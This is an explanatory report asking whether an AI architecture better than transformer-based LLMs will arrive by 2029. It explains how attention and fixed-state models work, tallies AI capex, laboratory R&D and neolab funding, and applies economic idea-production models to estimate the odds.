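# Will a new algorithm better than large language models arrive soon, given current investment in AI research?

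## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further with feedback on its answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Nearly all LLMs use the same architecture, the transformer. An architecture is the arrangement of computations inside a network, as distinct from its data, size and training method. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017, and it has remained the standard for nine years while spending on AI has grown enormously.

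This report asks whether an algorithm better than large language models will arrive soon, meaning by the end of 2029. Some people infer from the spending on AI research that one must be close. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as large a gain as the transformer was. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interpreted that remark as a retreat.

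### The argument and its four premises

The inference from money to an early successor runs through four premises:

1. Investment in AI research is large and growing.
2. A meaningful part of that investment goes to new architectures.
3. More research makes a discovery likelier.
4. Developers would test a discovery at large scale and adopt it.

A conclusion about 2029 needs all four premises. If the money buys chips, buildings and larger copies of existing designs, more of it won't help the search for a better design. If researchers find one but no large developer tries it, it won't get beyond a paper. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. The premise about research requires only that a discovery become likelier, so a rise in the yearly chance from 2% to 4% would satisfy it and still leave a successor by 2029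 improbable.

A better algorithm could also arrive soon even if the argument from investment is wrong, because a small group with little money might find the next architecture. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained the larger of their original transformers in three and a half days on eight processors.

Even people who take a successor to LLMs seriously disagree about whether more research brings its discovery nearer. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that fields gain researchers as their ideas get harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He argues that AI has gained researchers so fast that its next advance may come sooner. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a different learning algorithm to replace LLMs but doubts that money guarantees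 its discovery. He compares the problem to the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a $1 million prize. Billions of dollars over a decade might or might not have produced a proof, and the proof could still turn out to be short and elegant.

In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives reasons to expect both faster and slower adoption of a new design. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and the leading companies now have the computers to test a new design at full size. But he also thinks those companies will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. A discovery made elsewhere faces a further obstacle, because academic work makes up about a third of the field's papers but receives less than 10% of the citations, according to the survey in *ArchSpace* (2026), a public platform for validating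 architecture research.

Alexander also makes an estimate that doesn't depend on the premises, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. In the law's usual mathematical form, something that has lasted $t$ years has a $t/(t+s)$ chance of lasting another $s$ years. The transformer has lasted nine years, so it has a 75% chance of lasting three more, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance by 2029. This estimate is based only on the transformer's age, so it doesn't account for investment, and it applies to the discovery of a successor rather than its adoption.

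### How a large language model works

Before an LLM processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The LLM's neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers contain parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next.

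Training compares those probabilities with the token that followed. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 yields a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 yields 0.69. An optimisation procedure changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write text, the finished model produces one token, adds it to the input and runs again.

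Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two stages in the history of this training. Developers first rewarded answers that human raters liked. They now increasingly set tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, and reward the model for solving them. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this second method, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from predicting text.

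Developers measure the cost of all this in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 22 tokens per parameter, a ratio close to the most efficient one for transformers, therefore needs about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to many such training runs in order to predict the loss of larger ones. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, use this form:

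$$L(N,D) = E + (A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta})^{\gamma}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. The term in brackets shrinks as parameters and data grow, and the other letters are fitted constants. A new architecture can change those constants, so scaling laws are useful for comparing designs.

### What attention computes

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. A feed-forward network processes every token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and Vaswani and colleagues defined it in one line:

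$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer computes three vectors from each token's vector, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what to look for in the rest of the text, the key represents what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the information to pass along. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The superscript $T$ swaps the rows and columns of $K$, so that $QK^{T}$ multiplies every query with every key and gives one score per pair. Scores tend to grow with $d$, the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them in a range where training works well. Softmax then converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

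This example uses the three tokens "Anna", "said" and "she", with $d = 4$ and invented scores. The query of "she" gives 4 with the key of "Anna", 0 with the key of "said" and 2 with its own key. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ leaves 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises $e$ to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 1 and 2.72, then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 67%, 9% and 24%. The output for "she" is the average of the three value vectors with these weights, so most of it comes from "Anna", which is the information a later layer needs to continue the sentence.

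In an LLM, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. "Anna" therefore needs one score, "said" two and "she" three, or six in total. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ scores, which is 21 for six tokens, 500,500 for a thousand and about two million for two thousand. Doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the number of scores, so the computation needed for attention grows roughly with the square of the length.

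This was not a drawback in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes about $n^2 d$ operations and that a recurrent layer, the older design that handles tokens one after another, takes about $n d^2$. They were translating sentences, using vectors with $d = 512$ entries. For a sentence of $n = 50$ tokens, attention needed about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. It also let the hardware process all the tokens of a training text at once, while a recurrent layer had to finish each step before starting the next. At 262,000 tokens, a length that some current models accept, the same formulas and vector size give attention about 500 times as many operations as recurrence.

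### Models with a memory of fixed size

A fixed-state model avoids the growing cost by compressing everything so far into a memory of constant size. Linear attention shows how. Leave out the softmax, and the output for token $t$ is a sum over earlier tokens, $\sum_i (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. Ordinary algebra allows a different order of multiplication:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

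The table $S$ has $d \times d$ entries regardless of the text's length. The layer adds each new token's contribution to $S$ and doesn't have to keep the old keys and values, so the total work now grows in proportion to the text's length.

A fixed-size state also needs less memory on long texts. While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with every token. Sebastian Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* gives formulas for both kinds of memory. By those formulas, with 128 entries per vector, ordinary attention needs as much memory as a fixed state at 64 tokens and about 4,000 times as much at 262,000.

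Storing every token in $S$ loses precision. After "Anna", "said" and "she" have all gone into $S$, no separate record of "Anna" remains for a later token to look up. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a recurrent network reading a long book has to compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for later ones, and so loses connections between distant details. Newer designs manage the memory more carefully. Gated DeltaNet, for example, has one control for how fast old contents fade and another for how strongly a new token changes them. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti and colleagues, 2026) still reports that many models of this type fail at state tracking (following something that changes step by step) and that their savings are smaller on real hardware than in theory.

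### Three meanings of "new algorithm"

People who predict a new algorithm may mean different things. The mildest change is partial replacement, in which fixed-state layers replace some of the transformer's attention layers to form a hybrid. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model, for example, has 48 layers and repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so 36 layers have a fixed state and 12 can still look up individual tokens. Raschka says some attention layers remain because a fixed-size memory creates a bottleneck.

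Full replacement means a language model with no transformer layers. xLSTM 7B, for example, keeps feed-forward networks, which are much older than the transformer, but moves information between tokens only through a recurrent memory. It still learns by predicting text.

A different learning method would change that too. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, where his AlphaZero program beat the best chess software without training on human games. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of imitating human data. Such a system might use transformer layers, in which case it could replace LLMs without replacing the transformer.

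Some work fits none of these meanings. Text diffusion models, for example, start from a passage of blanks and fill in many tokens at a time. One of them, LLaDA, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 with attention in both directions. Its training objective is new, but it is still a transformer that learns by predicting hidden text.

### Three tests of "better"

"Better" is just as ambiguous. Researchers who compare architectures usually ask which one reaches a lower error with the same compute. They train both designs at several compute budgets and compare their scaling laws, a practice that *ArchSpace* describes as standard in industry. They can express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old design needs to match the new one.

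By this test, a full replacement has arguably arrived. In 672 training runs, Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at every compute budget they tried. But their largest models had 7 billion parameters and their transformer followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, so a larger budget or a better transformer might reverse the result. Three of the five researchers also work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

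A stricter test is whether a new algorithm scores higher than frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. Those scores depend on data, size and reinforcement learning as well as architecture. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compared eleven leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in September 2026. All eleven keep some mechanism for retrieving individual tokens, so none is a full fixed-state replacement, though five contain fixed-state layers.

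The remaining test is use, meaning whether the new design replaces transformers in the products that people rely on. Passing the other tests does not guarantee this, because a design with a lower loss may run slowly on existing chips or offer a gain too small to justify rebuilding the software around it.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a new algorithm and how "better" is tested. If hybrids count and the test is whether leading developers use them, the answer is already yes. If a model without transformer layers must outscore the frontier, none of Tan and colleagues' eleven models has done so. A different learning method may not be comparable on text-prediction error, because it may not predict text. It would then have to be judged on task performance and actual use, and such methods are far behind on both. Ineffable Intelligence has no product yet. Oliver Cameron, who runs a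 company building world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment changes), told Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 model.

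## How much is being invested, and in what

The largest figures cited for AI investment are the capital expenditures of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, now mainly data centres and their chips for these companies. In October 2026 the four expected to spend $720–740 billion that year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total range.

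In January they planned to spend about $640 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers.

Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, so further growth depends partly on lenders. For now, investment appears to be large and growing.

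Stanford University's AI Index puts global corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion for 2024, counting funding rounds, acquisitions and share purchases rather than capex. Like capex, this figure doesn't separate research from other spending. Adding the two would count some money twice, because an AI company that raises a billion dollars spends much of it renting data centres that Microsoft or Amazon built with their capex.

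### How much of the hardware reaches AI laboratories

Data centres also run the systems that choose videos and advertisements, and their owners rent capacity to outside customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending and computing power, estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, while their frontier laboratories use about 15%. The five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

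Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each laboratory's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computers, which roughly tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

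A laboratory with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one that produced GPT-4, the best model available in early 2023. About four of these companies could therefore test a new architecture at that size without buying more chips, though they would have to divert chips from other work. This removes one objection to the premise that developers would try a discovery at large scale.

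### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, when R&D made up 56% of its costs. These figures come from leaked audited accounts that the journalist Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them independently. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found it hard to know what to make of the leak. The accounts leave much unexplained, including which research the $19.18 billion paid for.

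The figure for 2026 is less reliable. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts OpenAI's R&D spending at $8.6 billion in the first quarter, or about $34 billion a year at that pace. This is at least consistent with the article's other numbers. OpenAI had a gross profit of $2.2 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion that quarter, which leaves about $2.9 billion for sales and administration after R&D. Sales and administration together averaged $1.8 billion a quarter in 2025.

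Anthropic's spending is better documented because the company filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* both report that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude took at most $640 million. By subtraction, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025. That last category may include office work as well as research, so the $5.93 billion may overstate research spending by an unknown amount.

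Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing capacity, in contracts that run as late as 2036. It can cancel most of them only in cases such as a supplier's failure to deliver. The contracts make a collapse in AI spending before 2029 less likely. However, some of the largest amounts are maximums, and Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

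These contracts buy chips that can train many kinds of neural network, so they do not tie Anthropic to transformers. But Anthropic reported that customers want more computing than it can supply, so a large test of an unproven design would use capacity it could otherwise sell.

### Serving, training and experiments

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending is the most detailed for any frontier laboratory. It is based on financial documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models) and $3 billion on training. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion, which brings R&D compute, including training, to $5 billion.

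Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The largest run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip per hour, for example, the run would cost about $346 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used in training and converted that into a dollar cost.

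The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. The other $4.5 billion paid for smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year assumption might be wrong. But even if Epoch AI had counted only $1 billion for research compute, final runs would still be just an eighth of the total.

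The proportions were similar at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

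Denain and Wu also caution that share of spending differs from share of computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. OpenAI's experiments therefore probably accounted for less than 90% of its R&D computation.

No equally detailed breakdown exists for later years, but inference has grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D's share is larger in the leaked accounts. According to Zitron, OpenAI's $17.2 billion Microsoft bill included $10.59 billion (62%) for R&D and $6.05 billion for the cost of serving its products. That bill covers only one supplier and may include more than compute. Zitron believes the R&D payments were mostly for training models, which is compatible with Epoch AI's findings only if "training" includes experiments.

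| Company and period | Running models for users | Final training runs | Experiments and other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | About $0.5 billion | About $4.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of compute | Final runs and experiments together: about half | Not separated from final runs |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4–3.0 billion | Final runs, experiments and internal use together: at least $5.9 billion | Not separated from final runs |

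Spending on alternatives to LLMs falls under experiments and other R&D, and neither company reports it separately. Most experiments probably improve existing models, since companies must test the data, size and reinforcement learning for each new release. These figures still give some support to the argument from investment, because if final training runs had taken 90% of R&D compute, little would have been left for any kind of search.

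### Companies that bet on something other than today's LLMs

Some of the search for a better algorithm takes place in neolabs, recently founded companies that put research first and often raise money before they have a product. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue kinds of research he said were hard to do there. He then founded a neolab called Core Automation, and by the end of that month he was reportedly seeking $500 million to $1 billion.

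The table lists the funding that these companies had announced, or that journalists had reported, by the dates shown, so it excludes any later rounds.

| Company | Sum | Date | Stated aim | Meaning of "new algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion (reported) | November 2025 | AI for engineering and manufacturing | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion in two rounds | September 2024 and April 2025 | A safe superintelligence as its first product | Undisclosed |
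| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | April 2026 | Systems that learn from their own experience | Different learning method |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | World models that can reason and plan | Different learning method |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | January 2026 | Models that learn from far less data | Different learning method |
| Pathway | $10 million | December 2024 | A brain-inspired successor to the transformer | Full replacement |
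| Core Automation | $500 million to $1 billion (sought) | January 2026 | Models that go on learning after release | Full replacement and different learning method |

The neolabs raised about $11.5 billion, excluding Core Automation, whose figure was a fundraising target. That is 1.6% of the four technology companies' planned capex for 2026. This percentage overstates the neolabs' relative spending, because they raised the money over about 20 months and will spend it over several years, while the capex covers a single year.

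Project Prometheus and Safe Superintelligence account for 80% of the $11.5 billion, and neither has published a design. Project Prometheus, whose co-chief executive is Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, could pursue its aim with transformers that learn from engineering data. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, runs Safe Superintelligence. He has argued that AI needs new research ideas more than larger models, but he has kept his ideas secret. The four companies that have declared an alternative and completed a funding round raised about $2.3 billion, or 0.3% of the capex. All but $10 million of that went to companies that want a different way of learning. Investors have put very little into neolabs that mainly aim to replace the transformer while still predicting text.

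Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion, and CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* confirmed this. Its investors include Alphabet and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. Dean's stated goal is to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

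Discovery Loop wants to automate the whole research cycle of proposing hypotheses, running experiments, evaluating results and learning from them, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). It will begin with machine-learning research and has already run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents improve its own models and infrastructure. Such a system might find a new architecture, but the table excludes Discovery Loop because Dean has not made replacing LLMs a goal. Including it would raise the total to $12.7 billion, or 1.7% of the capex.

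Dean also claims that each member of his team is at least ten times as productive as people in other organisations he knows. Infobae points out that the company has published no data to support this.

### What a neolab's money can buy

Dividing neolab funding by capex makes it look negligible, but the cost of an experiment matters more than the size of other companies' data centres. Denain and Wu use this formula to turn a number of operations into dollars:

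$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{P \times u \times 3600} \times r$$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $P$ is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and $r$ is its hourly rent. They set $P$ at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$. Suppose $u$ is 25% and $r$ is $2, both within the ranges they consider.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which by the formula means 7,300 chip-hours and a cost of about $15,000. Flapping Airplanes could pay for about 12,000 such runs with its $180 million if it spent nothing on salaries. A shortage of money is little obstacle to testing an idea at this size, and a university group could afford several runs.

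Training runs closer to the frontier cost more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in 2024, with between $10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a final run of that size would cost between $22 million and $112 million, so Flapping Airplanes could afford between one and eight. A new design would also need preparatory experiments. If the final run took 9.6% of R&D compute, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort would cost roughly $230 million to $1.2 billion.

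AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised about that much. They could perhaps train one model with as much compute as GPT-4o, which is no longer a frontier model, but would have little money left for a second attempt. A neolab that finds a promising design will probably need another funding round or a large partner to show that the design works at the frontier. A method that learned from far less data might avoid this limit, which is part of the appeal of Flapping Airplanes' approach.

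### Research on alternatives inside the large laboratories

The 1.6% also leaves out what large companies spend on alternatives themselves. These companies have often produced new designs, including the transformer and the hybrid Qwen3-Next. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, reportedly left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Infobae, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each hired a leading Google researcher that summer.

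Shazeer's move suggests that OpenAI considers architecture important enough to recruit one of the field's best-known researchers to work on it. It doesn't show how much compute he will have, or whether he is looking for a successor to the transformer or a more efficient version of it.

A rough calculation shows how much this hidden research might matter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half still goes to R&D, and final runs still take about a tenth of that half, about $22.5 billion is left for experiments and other research. Each 1% of that devoted to alternatives would be $225 million a year, more than Flapping Airplanes has raised in total. A 10% share would roughly match the $2.3 billion raised by the four companies with a declared alternative. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share is closer to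 zero or to 10%, and the difference could matter more than all the neolabs in the table combined.

Tworek's reason for leaving is some evidence that the share is low, at least for ideas far from OpenAI's main products. A laboratory with billions of dollars for experiments should have been able to support one senior researcher's project if its leaders wanted it. But Tworek was also about to raise money for a competitor, which gave him a reason to emphasise what OpenAI could not do.

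OpenAI's finances might narrow that room further. The company is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*. This gives it a strong incentive to favour experiments that improve the next product. It also has reason to want a much cheaper architecture, since a lower cost per answer would reduce its losses at once.

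Even complete accounts would not separate spending on improving LLMs from spending on replacing them, because the same experiment, such as a test of a new form of attention, might help with both. A project's cost also doesn't indicate how original it is. The original transformer, for example, cost a tiny fraction of any of the budgets above to train.

### Researchers and papers

AI developers spend less on staff than on compute. Epoch AI compared the two costs at MiniMax and Z.ai for parts of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff over nine months, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million over six. R&D compute cost each company at least two and a half times as much as its entire staff, including employees who do no research.

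Neolabs concentrate their money on even fewer people. Discovery Loop has 43 employees, so its first round comes to about $28 million each. Dean writes that they already run experiments on a similar scale to much larger organisations. A small team with that much compute can try many ideas, but a billion dollars spent this way funds only a few dozen researchers, many of whom were already working on AI elsewhere.

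There is no register of AI researchers, so conference submissions are used here as a rough guide to their number. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 3,240 submissions in 2017, the year it accepted the transformer paper. It received 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, almost seven times the 2017 figure.

Submissions are an imperfect measure of effort. A researcher may submit several papers a year, and authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Language models have also made papers quicker to write. Most submissions are not about new architectures, and the large laboratories keep much of their best work unpublished.

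Still, these problems cannot fully explain why spending has grown so much faster than the number of papers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 38% between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's R&D spending rose by 146%. Much of the new money has bought more compute for researchers. That would speed up the discovery of new architectures if progress is limited by how many experiments researchers can run, rather than by a shortage of ideas.

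## Whether more research spending produces new architectures

Economists use an idea production function to describe how research effort turns into discovery. The standard version comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as follows:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a program, so the left side is its growth rate. $I$ is research effort, often a count of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant.

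The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41%. Returns diminish like this when researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. If $\beta$ is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once $A$ has doubled.

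Extra investment in research helps only if $\lambda$ is greater than zero, and a large $\beta$ can offset the gain. Each doubling of $A$ divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$, and researchers can restore it only if effort rises by a factor of $2^{\beta/\lambda}$. Economists therefore summarise the long-run returns to research by the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. To keep up the pace each time $A$ doubles, researchers must double their effort if $r$ is 1 and quadruple it if $r$ is 0.5.

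### A worked illustration

The function describes gradual growth, but a successor to the transformer would be a single event. This illustration applies the same two effects to the chance of one discovery, starting from an assumed rate. Suppose that advances as important as the transformer arrive at random, once every nine years on average. The yearly rate $h$ is then 1/9, and the chance of at least one such advance within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-ht}$, which is 28% for three years and 43% for five.

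If research effort quadruples with a square-root return ($\lambda = 0.5$), the rate doubles to 2/9 a year, and the three-year and five-year chances rise to 49% and 67%. But if the next advance is also harder to find, so that the same effort finds it at half the rate, the rate falls back to 1/9 and the three-year chance to 28%.

The square root is also an assumption. Erdil and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds this to 0.4 and reduces it to 0.14 for spending, because it assumes 10% more money buys only about 3.5% more research labour. It treats 0.14 as a rough central value and considers values up to 1. The table shows the odds after a fourfold increase if difficulty stays the same.

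| Return to extra effort | Discovery rate multiplied by | Chance within three years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 1.0 | 28% | 43% |
| *GATE*'s value for spending (0.14) | 1.2 | 33% | 49% |
| Stockfish (0.39) | 1.7 | 44% | 62% |
| Square root (0.5) | 2.0 | 49% | 67% |
| Proportional (1) | 4.0 | 74% | 89% |

The low value of 0.14 may be right for part of the recent boom, because a neolab that hires researchers away from other AI companies raises salaries without adding anyone to the field. But chips are easier to buy than experienced researchers are to hire, so 0.14 may be too low if a shortage of compute is holding research back.

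### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the growth rate of technology in several industries. They measured effort as the number of researchers that R&D spending could hire, dividing the spending by researchers' wages. The density of transistors on computer chips, for example, has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

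Other industries show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that research on corn and soybeans grew at least sixfold, or more than twentyfold counting only plant breeding and engineering, while yields rose no faster than before. Cotton and wheat had long periods in which steady research brought steady growth in yields.

The result is worse for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that $r$ is about 0.32, so each time productivity doubled, research would have to increase eight to nine times to keep productivity growing at the same rate. If the search for architectures worked like this, even the present growth in spending might not be enough to keep progress steady.

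Researchers disagree about whether a falling growth rate means that research is getting harder. Clancy imagines a cook who invents one recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10% when there are ten and by 1% when there are a hundred, though the cook is just as inventive. An essay published by the OECD describes the same disagreement about crops, where constant research can bring constant absolute gains but a falling growth rate. Clancy answers that growth models already allow for this, because researchers' tools improve as the economy grows. But the question here is how long a successor to the transformer will take to arrive, and a falling growth rate does not necessarily mean a longer wait.

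Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In the US data, research and productivity rise together so steadily that 67 years of observations give only about three observations' worth of information for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. They also could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity ($\lambda = 0$) at the usual threshold ($p = 0.13$). These results weaken the case that ideas are getting harder to find, and equally the case that more researchers produced the growth, which the argument from investment depends on.

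### Estimates for software and machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy summarises. He measured effort by counting the people who published on a topic, and progress by results on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, so the average researcher contributed less. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs (networks of connected items).

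Besiroglu later worked with Erdil and Ho to estimate $r$ for four kinds of software. They again measured effort by the number of authors, but measured progress by how quickly the computation or data needed for the same task fell. In the table, sample efficiency is how little practice a reinforcement learning program needs, SAT solvers solve logic puzzles, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits. The last column is calculated from their central estimates of $r$.

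| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of $r$ (90% range) | Effort needed after each doubling to keep the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.6 times |
| Sample efficiency, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 1.2 times |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.9 times |

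These returns are much better than those for the US economy. The ranges are wide because each field has only one measurement of progress. The paper also warns that the results depend on who is counted as a researcher.

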